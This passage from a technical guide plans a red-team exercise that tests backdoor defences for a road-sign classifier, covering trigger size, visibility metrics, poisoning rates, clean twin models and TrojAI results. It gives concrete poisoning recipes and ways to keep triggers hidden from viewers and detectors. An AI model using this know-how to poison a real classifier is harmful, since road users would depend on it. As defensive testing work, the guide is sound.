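Whether an object looks innocent depends on the picture. Xiang and colleagues put a tennis ball in a photograph of a chihuahua, where it attracts little attention, and note that a flying bird would suit pictures with sky but not underwater scenes. They worked hard to make their triggers look natural, but accept that this makes no difference when testing a defence in which nobody looks at the images.

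At the road-sign company, people see only the pictures that set off an alarm. A patch three pixels wide measures less than a millimetre on an ordinary monitor at actual size, so an analyst scrolling through thumbnails could easily miss it. The same analyst would see it at once if the software enlarged each picture tenfold.

The plan can define "visible" with a short viewing test. Three employees who haven't seen the patches look at 100 images, each enlarged to 320 × 320 pixels and shown for two seconds. Half the images carry a patch, and the referee draws the patched images from different trials. The patches count as visible if the employees pick out at least 90% of the patched images, on average, and wrongly pick at most 10% of the others. The test keeps the red team from drifting towards invisible triggers, which need a different kind of limit.

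### Which properties affected detection in TrojAI

To learn in advance which patches would be hardest to detect, Reese and colleagues studied the results of TrojAI's better detectors. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's properties, to predict the detector's output. They then measured how much each property shifted that output.

The findings on trigger size are contradictory. In an August 2022 round using networks that locate objects in pictures, backdoor detectors were right 89% of the time when the largest trigger covered less than 6% of the object, and 78% when it covered more. Yet Reese and colleagues conclude that bigger triggers made detection easier. Judging by the counts behind the 89%, only about 11 models had the smaller triggers.

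The effect of the poisoning rate is also unclear. In the February 2021 image round, the share of images with the trigger changed detection accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The discussion of that round describes common triggers as harder to detect, but its closing summary lists rare triggers as harder.

The image round of September 2022 deserves more weight because the evaluators balanced the models' properties more carefully. Accuracy on poisoned models fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a filter over the whole image. The number of triggers and their detailed configuration shifted accuracy by 2% at most. In a February 2023 object-detection round, almost no trigger property affected the best team's detectors. Two weaker teams' detectors were sensitive to the patch's minimum area, and one of those teams also had trouble with grey polygons and polygons with few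 sides.

Even the larger rounds covered very few of the possible combinations of properties. The February 2021 analysis used about 300 models, while some 900 million combinations were possible. These results do not support a general rule that either small or large patches are harder to detect.

The company should therefore vary the trigger's size deliberately, as NIST did in June 2020, by using two sizes in equal numbers. If 50 of the 100 held-out trials contain backdoors, each size appears in 25, and a difference in detection rate of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

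### The specification for the road-sign trigger

If the 20 practice trials all turned stop signs into the same speed limit, the defenders could work out the planned error, so these trials use other classes. The referee also keeps a full record of each trigger. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* lists the trigger image and a set of triggered examples among the files stored with a poisoned model, and the company can store the same files.

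| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size | 3 × 3 pixels (0.88% of the image) in half of the backdoored trials and 5 × 5 (2.4%) in the other half, measured in the 32 × 32 image that the classifier receives |
| Position | Entirely on the sign; one position per trial, the same in training and test images |
| Shape, texture and opacity | Plain square, fully opaque |
| Colour | One random colour per trial; it must differ from the pixels it covers by at least 80 on average, on the 0–255 scale, in red, green or blue |
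| Effect | Stop signs read as one speed-limit class; other patched signs still read correctly |
| Altered images | 236 stop signs with false labels and 164 decoys with true ones |
| Visibility | Patches pass the two-second viewing test |
| Movement check | Referee also reports the ASR with the patch moved by one, two and three pixels |
| Physical check | Red team sticks printed patches on a stop sign in the company's yard and takes 50 photographs; the referee reports the results separately |
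| Practice trials | Same limits, different source and target classes |
| Records | Trigger image, position, colour, classes and triggered examples for every backdoored trial; only the referee and the red team have access until scoring ends |

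## Setting limits for an invisible trigger

The road-sign specification limits a patch's size, position and minimum contrast. None of these limits suits a faint tint, which covers the whole image, has no position and may change the original by only a few brightness levels. An invisible trigger is a change small enough that a person is unlikely to notice it, so the plan has to define "small enough". Testers can cap the change to any pixel, cap the average error, use a score designed to imitate human vision, or show the images to people, but these methods often give different results.

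### The largest change and the average change

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. The maximum-change norm is the largest difference between the original image *x* and the triggered image *x′* in any of these numbers:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

If a trigger raises one value by 8 levels and all the others by 3, the norm is 8. A cap of 8 is common in research on adversarial examples. A low cap doesn't rule out a working backdoor, since *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) reports an ASR close to 100% with changes of at most 1 level, the smallest change possible in an ordinary 8-bit image.

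The norm ignores how many pixels change. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, takes this into account by using the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher PSNR means the images are closer. If every value changes by 8 levels, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(65,025 / 64) = 30.1 dB.

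| Change | Image size | Largest change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 1 level | Any | 1 | 48.1 dB |
| Every pixel by 8 levels | Any | 8 | 30.1 dB |
| One pixel from black to white | 32 × 32 | 255 | 30.1 dB |
| 3 × 3 patch, by 80 levels in all three colours | 32 × 32 | 80 | 30.6 dB |
| 3 × 3 patch from black to white | 32 × 32 | 255 | 20.6 dB |
| 3 × 3 patch from black to white | 224 × 224 | 255 | 37.5 dB |

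A plainly visible patch in a large image has a PSNR 7 dB higher than a faint change to every pixel, because PSNR averages the patch's error over 50,176 pixels. Even in the company's small images, a patch that differs from the sign by 80 levels would pass a PSNR limit of 30 dB. PSNR alone therefore cannot separate visible triggers from invisible ones. A cap of 8 levels on the largest change to any pixel would exclude every patch in the table.

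Tightening a PSNR limit can also weaken the backdoor. *IU* (2026), an attack paper, tested limits from 26 to 34 dB. At 28 dB the trigger was barely visible and the ASR was high, but at 32 and 34 dB the ASR fell.

### Scores designed to imitate human vision

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images in small windows and averages the results. In each window it compares brightness, contrast and the arrangement of light and dark:

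$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here *y* is the triggered image, μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is the variance of brightness within the window, and σ<sub>xy</sub> measures whether the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

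Brightening a flat grey area from 100 to 108 gives an SSIM of 0.997. Raising half its pixels by 8 levels and lowering the other half by 8, in a fine checkerboard, gives 0.48. Both changes have a PSNR of 30.1 dB. SSIM is much more sensitive to added texture than to a uniform change in brightness, which is reasonable, since people notice texture on a plain surface.

But SSIM is also an average, so it has the same problem with patches as PSNR. With windows 11 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 image has 45,796 windows, and at most 169 of them touch a 3 × 3 patch. Even if all 169 scored zero, the image would score 0.996. *BEAGLE* (2023) reports an SSIM of 0.95 for a visible patch on ImageNet photographs and 0.89 for a trigger labelled "Invisible". The PSNR order was reversed, with 22.7 dB for the patch and 29.5 dB for the trigger.

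LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, runs two images through a network trained to classify pictures and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Its developers weighted those responses to match human judgements. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean greater differences. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) compared network-based scores and SSIM with people's choices of which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. SSIM matched those choices about 63% of the time, no better than a plain pixel-by-pixel difference, and the network-based scores matched them more often.

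LPIPS is also unreliable for patches. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) tested seven trigger types on four datasets, and the patch had the best (lowest) LPIPS score on all four, between 0.004 and 0.007. The paper suggests that LPIPS may be less sensitive to small local changes. But *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) found high LPIPS scores for patches. The results could differ because the patches took up different shares of the image, so a score means little unless the tester also gives the image size.

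There is also no agreed passing score. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes SSIM scores above 0.49 as high, but the flat grey area with the checkerboard scored almost the same.

### Blended patterns, waves and warps

A blended trigger mixes a second image into the whole picture, like a faint double exposure. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used this formula:

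$$x' = (1 - a)\,x + a\,t$$

A blended trigger uses the patch formula with the same fractional mask value, the blend ratio *a*, at every position. It changes a pixel of value *x* by *a*(*t* − *x*), where *t* is the pattern's value at that position. The change is largest when the pattern is white and the pixel black, or the reverse, so at *a* = 0.1 a pixel can move by up to 25.5 levels. To guarantee a change of at most 8 levels on any picture, *a* has to be about 8 / 255 = 0.031 or less. The standard setting in BackdoorBench is 0.2 (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*), which allows changes of up to 51 levels.

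The visibility of a blended trigger depends on its pattern as well as the blend ratio. Chen and colleagues blended two patterns into photographs of faces at a ratio of 0.2. A Hello Kitty cartoon showed up like a watermark, while a pattern of random dots was hard to notice.

They also used different ratios in training and testing. With 115 poisoned training images blended with the random pattern at 0.2, the ASR was 53.7% when the test images used the same ratio. It reached 97.4% when the test images used 0.5, which can move a pixel by more than 127 levels. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, likewise trained with a faint trigger and also tested with a full-strength one. Using a stronger trigger at test time is realistic if people check the training data but not the live images. However, it doesn't test a trigger that is invisible at both stages, so the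 plan should state the trigger strength for each.

Some blends cover only part of the image. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a public testbed, uses one formula for both patches and blends, with a mask for where the trigger goes and a separate number for how strongly it shows. Testers should be careful when copying settings between formulas, because a mask value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged in *TrojanZoo* but marks it for change in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025).

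A wave trigger adds regular light and dark stripes to an image. In BackdoorBench, the wave brightens or darkens pixels by up to 40 levels. Its average squared change is 800, which gives a PSNR of about 19 dB. This is lower than the PSNR of a 3 × 3 patch that turns black pixels white in a 32 × 32 image.

A warping trigger shifts parts of the picture slightly, as uneven window glass does, without adding anything to it. The model learns to respond to that distortion. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced this type because people are bad at noticing small geometric changes. The maximum-change norm is unsuitable for warps because moving the edge between a white sign and a dark background by half a pixel can change the pixels along that edge by more than 100 levels, yet the sign looks the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM wasn't designed for geometric distortion either. A better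 limit is the maximum distance any point in the picture may move.

### What people noticed

*Flashy Backdoor* (2024) warns that manual inspection is slow, subjective and prone to error, which is a good reason not to have people check every image. But somebody still has to decide what SSIM or PSNR a trigger needs to count as invisible, and the obvious way to set that limit is to test it with viewers.

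Nguyen and Tran ran such a test on German road signs. For each trigger type, they mixed 25 original images with triggered copies of the same images. They explained to 40 people how the attack worked and asked them whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per type. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, which would be 50% if people were guessing.

| Trigger | Triggered images judged genuine | Genuine images judged triggered | All wrong answers |
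|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Wave | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Artificial reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

Wu and colleagues class blended patterns and reflections as invisible and the BadNets patch as visible. But viewers in Nguyen and Tran's study missed the patch more often than blended patterns or reflections. Such results depend on the strength of each trigger, and Nguyen and Tran chose the settings while promoting their own warping trigger. Still, a tester can't assume that a trigger is invisible just because a benchmark classes it that way.

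The warp was much harder to spot, but viewers still caught 61% of the warped images. They recognised some because a round sign was no longer quite round or a straight edge curved slightly. These viewers knew what to look for, which company employees normally would not.

Later attacks brought viewers closer to guessing. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024), viewers were wrong 4.9% of the time about one older attack and 49.5% of the time about the paper's own, although slight colour changes were still detectable in some images. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, followed Nguyen and Tran's method and reported a fooling rate of 8.3% for a BadNets patch, close to the original result.

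The road-sign company can adapt the method. Ten employees see examples of the trigger, and each then judges whether it is present in 100 new images, half of which contain it. The images are enlarged to 320 × 320 pixels, and there is no time limit. The trigger counts as invisible if the employees judge at most 60% of the images correctly. Nguyen and Tran's warp would fail, with 72% judged correctly. A trigger that fails both this test and the two-second test for visible patches is unsuitable for either exercise, and the red team should make it fainter or stronger.

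### Hidden from people or hidden inside the model

Software may easily detect a trigger that people can't see. Abad and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stealth. An attack can be hard to detect in the input image, whether a person or a program examines it. It can also be hard to detect in the model's features, which are the internal responses the network computes from an image, or in the weights of the finished network.

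They give an example of each combination they consider important. Adap-Blend, a blended attack, is stealthy in the features but not in the input, while WaNet is stealthy in the input but not in the features. The Grond attack is stealthy in all three. Only 9 of the 183 defence papers they surveyed reported any measure of stealth, so most published results don't show which kind of stealth a defence can handle.

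*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* compared how visible attacks are with how a network processes them during training. A frequency-based trigger called FTrojan was nearly invisible, with a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM of 1.00, yet the network processed its images very differently from clean ones. BadNets patches were easy to see, but images containing them blended in well with clean images by the paper's measure of the network's internal processing. The company therefore has no reason to assume that an invisible trigger will be harder for its model inspector to find.

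Whether a trigger is stealthy in the features also depends on the check used. Nguyen and Tran ran a feature-based check on the warped training images from their WaNet attack and could not separate them from clean ones at all, but Abad and colleagues list WaNet as conspicuous in the features. A test plan that calls a trigger "stealthy" should name the check that failed to detect it.

### Triggers that disappear before a defence runs

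Pipelines resize, crop and compress images for reasons unrelated to security. These steps can destroy a trigger, and a careless tester may then wrongly credit a defence.

**Resizing.** Suppose the contractor delivers 128 × 128 pixel images and the company shrinks them to 32 × 32 by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. A trigger that raises every pixel by 8 levels still does so after resizing. A fine checkerboard of +8 and −8 averages to zero, so resizing removes it. A 3 × 3 patch that turns black pixels white and falls inside one block becomes a single grey pixel, 143 levels brighter than before. Other resizing methods give different results, so the test has to use the company's own software.

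Image files normally store pixel values as whole numbers, but programs often calculate with fractions. Blending a pixel of 100 with a pattern value of 140 at *a* = 0.01 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100 when the file is saved. A red team that measures ASR on images in memory may therefore be testing a trigger that disappears when the images are saved.

**JPEG compression.** JPEG software divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily because people are least likely to notice their loss. Many invisible triggers consist of such fine detail. In *Checkerboard* (2026), JPEG quality settings from 50 to 85 kept the attack success rate (ASR) of a fine-grained trigger below 1%.

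Li, Chen and Chen used a neural network codec to compress both clean and poisoned images before training. On German road signs, the ASR was 30.6% for FTrojan and 72.3% for WaNet with one classifier, and 16.1% and 60.8% with another. JPEG 2000, a conventional format, gave similar results to the neural codec on photographs of general objects. Both papers also report attacks that survive compression, so a company shouldn't treat JPEG as a defence.

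A common training step adds a 4-pixel border to a 32 × 32 image and cuts out a random 32 × 32 piece. A 3 × 3 patch in the bottom right corner stays whole in 25 of the 81 possible crops and disappears in 32. Turner and colleagues note that such steps can obscure a trigger during training and weaken the attack. A pattern that covers the whole image shifts when cropped but can't disappear this way.

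Moving a patch can reduce its ASR far more than adding noise does. Besides shifting a patch by a few pixels, Li and colleagues mirror-reversed the test images, which cut the patch's ASR from 100% to 0.8%. Shrinking the images by four pixels and padding them at random cut it to 1.5%. Random noise left the ASR at 100%, even when it was strong enough to reduce clean accuracy from 94.1% to 36.4%. A backdoor triggered by warping still worked on 96% of the 50 warped images that Nguyen and Tran displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone.

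The red team can check for these losses before the defenders see anything:

1. Save clean images and their triggered copies in the format a supplier would use, then load them again.
2. Run both sets through the company's normal cropping, resizing and compression. Compare each pair before and after, using the same random crop for both images, and record the largest change and the PSNR.
3. Train the model on the processed images with every defence switched off.
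4. Measure the ASR on triggered test images with and without the normal processing.

If the ASR is 95% without processing and 10% with it, the drop is due to the processing, not the run-time filter. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a defence paper, describes a milder case in which the detector caught slightly fewer triggered images from one attack at a JPEG quality of 20, but the ASR did not rise. The paper concludes that the trigger had stopped working on those images. Counting them as dangerous misses would make the detector look worse than it was.

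### What to specify, and when to run each test

| Item | Visible patch | Invisible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Width in pixels and share of the image | Whole image, unless the plan names a region |
| Position | On the sign, the same in training and testing | No position for a whole-image pattern, but the same alignment in training and testing |
| Strength | Fully opaque, with a minimum contrast of 80 levels | At most 8 levels in any colour value; for a blend, *a* of 0.031 or less; for a warp, a maximum distance moved |
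| Scores to report | Largest change and PSNR, for comparison | Largest change, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, with the image size; none is a pass mark by itself |
| Human test | Viewers pick out at least 90% of patched images and wrongly pick at most 10% of others | Informed viewers judge at most 60% of images correctly |
| Where to measure | The 32 × 32 image that the classifier receives | That image and the file the supplier delivers |
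| Training and test strength | The same | The same; results with a stronger test trigger go in a separate column |
| Survival check | ASR with the patch moved by one, two and three pixels | ASR after saving, resizing, cropping and compression, with defences off |
| Claim about stealth | None | Hidden from people; any claim about features or weights needs its own check |
| When to test | First, as a positive control, and again after any change to the pipeline | After the pipeline has passed the patch test, especially if the company relies on people to spot altered images |

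## Building the test models and checking that the backdoor works

The road-sign plan calls for 20 practice trials and 200 hidden ones. The backdoored trials need a backdoor that works, because otherwise a "miss" may mean only that there was nothing to find. Abad and colleagues had this problem when they tested detectors on poisoned classifiers of handwritten digits. A BadNets patch had an average attack success rate (ASR) above 99.9% on all four types of network, but two other attacks averaged less than 6%. They note that a low detection rate is reasonable for those two.

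To build a trial, the red team splits the data, poisons part of the training set and trains a model on that set. It then trains a matching clean model and measures both. The referee accepts or rejects the pair, and draws the hidden trials from the accepted models.

### Splitting and poisoning the data

The company can't measure the result on the 40,000 training images, because a model can memorise them, so it sets aside another 12,000 labelled images. The red team uses 2,000 of these to choose settings, such as when to stop training, and keeps the other 10,000, including 400 stop signs, for the final measurements. Repeated photographs of the same sign should all go in the same set, because otherwise a model could score well by remembering that sign.

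The red team then picks 236 of the contractor's 800 stop signs at random, stamps the patch on them and changes their labels to "50 km/h". It also stamps the 164 decoys, without changing their labels. A log lists every altered file with its old label, new label, patch position and hash. The referee needs this log to score the data screen, and the red team needs the unaltered originals to train the clean model.

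For each model in TrojAI's third image round, NIST stored the configuration, the accuracy on example images, and statistics for every epoch (one pass through the training data).

Records of which models are poisoned can be wrong. In TrojAI's first image round, a software bug left six models that NIST had labelled as poisoned without any trigger. Four were among the 1,000 public models and two among the 100 test models. If half the test models carried the "poisoned" label, a perfect detector would have appeared to miss 2 of 50, or 4%. The company's red team can guard against this by comparing the finished training files with the originals and checking that exactly 400 differ.

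### How many images to poison

Abad and colleagues tested defences at four poisoning rates, and also with no poison at all.

| Poisoning rate | Why they chose it | Altered images in the road-sign set | Could the contractor do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | A subtle attack, used in 5% of the papers they reviewed | 200 | Yes |
| 1% | One of the two most common rates | 400 | Yes, by altering 10% of its delivery |
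| 5% | The other most common rate | 2,000 | Only by altering half of its delivery |
| 20% | A less subtle attack, used in 10% of the papers | 8,000 | No, it delivers only 4,000 images |

Only 236 of the company's 400 altered images, the stop signs, train the model to give the wrong answer, and they are 0.59% of the set. The rate is much higher as a share of the target class, which is how NIST reported it for TrojAI. The first image round used about 10% or 50% of the target class, and in the second round NIST varied the share from 1% to 50%. If the company has 2,000 genuine "50 km/h" signs, the 236 mislabelled stop signs make up 10.6% of all the images with that label, so nearly the same dataset could be described as 1% or 10% poisoned, depending on the denominator.

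A higher poisoning rate usually makes a backdoor easier to plant, but it doesn't always make the test harder for the defence. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe a trade-off in which poisoning more images makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Wu and colleagues give an example involving a training safeguard that sets aside the images it ranks as most suspicious and later makes the model unlearn them. Against a clean-label attack at a rate of 5%, none of the 500 images it set aside were poisoned, but at 10% all 500 were.

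Other defences do worse as the poisoning rate rises. In tests by Abad and colleagues on photographs in 100 classes, a data screen called Metasift left an average ASR of 8.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 68.3% at 20%. With a training safeguard called Trap and Replace, the average ASR fell from 26.7% to 17.5% over the same range. In TrojAI's first round, NIST saw no clear relationship between the poisoned share of the target class and the detectors' scores.

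Therefore, no single poisoning rate is the hardest case, and the company may as well keep the 1% that suits a contractor. The red team can train a few pilot models to check whether 1% is enough to plant the backdoor. If it isn't, the team can use three decoys per class instead of four, which frees 41 images for stop signs without exceeding the limit.

### Training from scratch or from an existing model

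The red team should train with the company's own network and settings, because poison that works in one setup can fail in another. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), which introduced tools for building backdoored models, reports that success on handwritten digits depended on the trigger, the poisoning rate and the batch size (the number of images used for each weight update). Wu and colleagues trained five types of network in the same way at a 5% poisoning rate. The BadNets patch easily created a backdoor in PreAct-ResNet18 but failed on EfficientNet-B3.

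Training from scratch starts with random weights. A number called the seed determines those weights and usually the order of the images. Fine-tuning starts with a trained model and trains it further. The choice between training from scratch and fine-tuning affects which detectors do well.

If a tester fine-tunes one base model a hundred times, the resulting models have similar weights. A detector that has the base model can subtract the base weights from a suspect model's weights and examine the difference. Reese and colleagues say this made detection much easier for methods that analyse weights. Models trained from scratch with different seeds have very different weights, so a detector has no single reference to subtract. Trigger inversion, which searches for a small input change that sends many images to one class, worked better on these models.

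TrojAI trained its models from scratch whenever it could, because the evaluators wanted a harder and more realistic problem. They fine-tuned the large language models because training those from scratch was too expensive.

Backdoors in fine-tuned models aren't always easy to detect. *Tracks*, which sets out the rules of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, describes backdoored networks that the organisers fine-tuned from clean ones and deliberately made hard to detect. Standard detectors did substantially worse on these than on ordinary backdoored networks. But the organisers changed more than the networks' initial weights, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning itself hid the backdoors.

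The road-sign company trains its real models from scratch, so it should train the test models from scratch too. If it later switches to fine-tuning a downloaded model, it will have to test its inspector again.

### A clean twin for every backdoored model

Developers often train a detector on models labelled clean or backdoored. Such a detector can rely on any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to the backdoor. Some TrojAI detectors used simple statistics, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer, and ordinary training choices can change all of these.

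Suppose the red team trains its backdoored models for 30 epochs and its clean ones for 20. The longer training gives the backdoored models an average weight size of 1.2, against 1.0 for the clean ones. A detector that flags everything above 1.1 will get a perfect score in the exercise by picking up the longer training rather than a backdoor. If the company then trains its real models for 30 epochs, the detector will flag them all.

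| Mismatch | What a detector might pick up instead of the backdoor |
|---|---|
| More epochs for one group | Larger weights, more confident answers |
| A lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights) for one group | Weights closer to their starting values |
| Poisoned copies added to one group's data | More adjustments per epoch, because the dataset is larger |
| Clean models taken from the company's archive | Older software, different cameras, different file dates |

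The comparison by Abad and colleagues seems to contain a mismatch. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their ResNet-18 network averaged 57.7% accuracy when they trained it without an attack. With each of five attacks, its accuracy on clean images was between 63.8% and 65.2%. Poisoning is unlikely to improve accuracy by six points, so the clean run probably differed in some other way or went wrong. A detector that only measured accuracy could have told these clean and poisoned models apart. On the other three networks, the clean and poisoned models' accuracies were within 1.5 points of each other.

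Lukas and Kerschbaum define a fair detection test as one that pairs a clean model with a poisoned model, both starting from the same weights and trained on the same total number of images. The road-sign team can match the two more closely by training the clean model on the same 40,000 images, with the 400 altered ones in their original form and correctly labelled. Both models also use the same image order, number of epochs, learning rate and software. Each new pair gets a new seed.

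The backdoored model is trained on 236 fewer correctly labelled stop signs than its twin, about 15% of the total, so it may be slightly worse at recognising clean ones. This difference should stay because a real attack of this kind would have the same effect, and a defence that detects it should be counted as successful.

The referee can check the matching in two ways. One is to try to tell clean models from backdoored ones using only file size, file date and training time. If this works better than guessing, the red team has to rebuild the models. The other is to train ten extra clean models for 50% more epochs and run the inspector on them. If the inspector flags these more often than the ordinary clean models, it is reacting to the length of training.

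### How TrojAI selected its models

The evaluators trained 28,235 models beyond the 19,264 they used in the official rounds. Reese and colleagues explain that these leftover models either failed the accuracy criteria or were extras from training in bulk. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the public record for the leftover models, adds that some failed on attack success rate (ASR) and warns that the models may be poorly trained.

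The record doesn't separate failures from extras, so the 28,235 leftover models can't be taken as a count of failures. More than half of them, 15,464, came from a single language round. Only 2,702 were image classifiers, from two rounds that used 3,167 models in total.

NIST reports accuracy above 99% for the models in the first three image rounds, but doesn't give a figure for the minimum attack success rate (ASR).

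The high accuracy was meant to reduce false alarms caused by ordinary classification errors. If a clean model often mistakes yield signs for "50 km/h" signs, a small change to a yield sign will easily cause that mistake, and a detector that searches for such changes may report a trigger.

Adversarial examples cause the same confusion, so the evaluators used adversarial training from the third image round onward. In this training, software alters some of the images to make the model fail, and the model trains on the altered images with their correct labels. In the third round, the software could change each colour value by up to 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255, and it altered 10% or 30% of the batches. The 1,008 training models in the fourth round also had adversarial training, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record for that round.

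Adversarial training of this type teaches a model to withstand faint changes across the whole image. A bold patch changes a few pixels by much more than 16 levels, so the training may do less to remove weaknesses to patches. This could be one reason the false alarms continued.

### Accepting or rejecting a model

The company can't simply copy TrojAI's 99% accuracy requirement. TrojAI's models sorted artificial signs into 5 to 25 classes, while the company has 43 classes of real ones. Wu and colleagues trained five networks on unpoisoned images from the German road-sign collection that the company's task resembles. The networks' accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 98.5%, so all five would have failed. It makes more sense to compare each backdoored model's accuracy with that of its clean twin.

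| Check | Test images | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoor works | 400 stop signs with the patch | The backdoored model reads at least 95% as the target class; its clean twin reads at most 5% that way |
| Normal accuracy is intact | 10,000 clean images | Within 1 percentage point of the clean twin overall, and within 3 points for stop signs and for the target class |
| Other patches don't work | The same stop signs with each of ten different squares | The backdoored model reads at most 10% as the target class |
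| Other signs keep their labels | Signs from the other 41 classes with the patch | Accuracy within 3 points of the clean twin's on the same images |
| The result is repeatable | All of the above, with three seeds | All three models pass |

All the images go through the company's normal resizing and compression first, with the defences off.

The Trojan Detection Challenge set a similar pass mark. In one part of the contest, entrants submitted 200 backdoored networks, and the organisers rejected any entry with an average ASR below 97%. However, an entry could reach that average with six networks that had no working backdoor, if the other 194 had an ASR of 100%. The company should therefore apply its pass mark to each model.

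The limit for the clean twin also matters, because a patch can cause errors in a model that has no backdoor, as the yellow square did in the BadNets test.

**Clean accuracy.** Stop signs and the target class have separate limits because an average can hide a large drop in one class, as it did in the original BadNets traffic-sign test. The average can also drop. On the photographs in 100 classes, Abad and colleagues' ResNet-18 had an average accuracy of 76.9% without an attack and 68.5% with a BadNets patch, while two other networks changed by less than one point. The company would reject a model that lost eight points, since a simple accuracy check might expose it.

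**Other patches.** A model that has learned "any square on a stop sign means 50 km/h" has a different backdoor from the one in the referee's records. It is also too easy to detect. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge built a detector that stamps random patterns on images and averages the model's outputs. A clean model's outputs should be spread over many classes, but a model with an unspecific backdoor often predicts the target class, so the detector can flag it without finding the real trigger. The organisers therefore trained their backdoored networks to respond only to the exact pattern.

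The company's plain squares may well fail this check, because coloured squares look much alike. If they do, the red team can make some of the decoys stop signs that carry a different square but keep their true label.

**Seeds.** Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable under most defences, but the ASR varied noticeably under more than half of them. They measured the ASR after applying each defence, so the variation could come from the defence, the backdoor or both. Either way, one model per trigger is too few to rely on. If all three of the company's models pass, the referee picks one at random for the trial, because picking the one with the highest ASR would make the backdoors look more reliable than they are.

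Some models will fail the check, so the red team has to train spares. If four in five backdoors pass, the team needs to train about 63 models to get 50 that work. Each replacement must use the same patch size as the model it replaces. The 3 × 3 patches will probably fail more often than the 5 × 5 ones, so without this rule the test set would gradually shift towards larger patches.

The referee should keep the rejected models. A backdoor that works on 60% of stop signs fails the first check but would still be dangerous on a road. The referee should report detection results for these weaker backdoors in a separate column. The data screen can be scored as usual, since the poisoned images are in the training set whether or not the model learned from them.

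### Public toolkits

The red team doesn't have to write all of this software itself.

| Toolkit | What it standardises | Use in the road-sign exercise |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | The whole run, from preparing the data to attack, defence and measurement | Comparing defences under the same conditions |
| TrojanZoo | Attacks, defences and their evaluation, in interchangeable modules | A second implementation to check results against |
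| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Mainly tests with adversarial examples | Checking clean models for weaknesses that nobody planted |
| TrojAI software framework | The production of poisoned datasets and models in large numbers | Building the trials |

BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo are the most alike. Wu and colleagues counted 8 attacks and 14 defences in TrojanZoo, and 8 attacks and 9 defences in the first version of BackdoorBench. The main technical difference they describe is programming style. BackdoorBench also reports how often a model classifies triggered images correctly, which is useful because a defence can lower the ASR while the model still assigns those images to other wrong classes.

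Its published results come from basic training without augmentation such as random cropping. Wu and colleagues say this is why some of their models have low accuracy. The company should use its own training settings instead, or it will be testing backdoors in a model it would never use.

BackdoorBench was still growing in 2024, but some of its methods may no longer run, because research software can break when the libraries it depends on change. Before choosing a toolkit, the red team should check the date of the last release and the unanswered bug reports, then try to reproduce a published result. A good candidate is BackdoorBench's PreAct-ResNet18 on German road signs, which should reach about 98.5% clean accuracy before anyone adds a patch.

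## How each defence stage responds to a patch

Suppose one backdoored trial of the road-sign exercise uses a yellow square of 3 × 3 pixels. The contractor's delivery includes the 236 mislabelled stop signs and the 164 correctly labelled decoys. The data screen runs first, followed by the training safeguard, the model inspector and the run-time filter. If there is an alarm, the company may also try to remove the backdoor.

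Most of the methods below date from 2018 to 2021. Each checks for one trace of the patch, so it is easy to see what an alarm means. Each also relies on an assumption about the patch, and the company's own patch breaks some of these assumptions.

### Screening the training data

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) screen suspect data by first training an ordinary model on it. They then pass every training image through the model and record the image's features, a list of numbers from one of the last layers.

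In the trial, the images labelled "50 km/h" are 2,000 genuine signs and 236 stop signs with the square. Only the square distinguishes those stop signs from ordinary ones, so the network has to respond strongly to it to get their labels "right". The two groups therefore end up far apart in the features, even though they share a label. The screen gives each image an outlier score:

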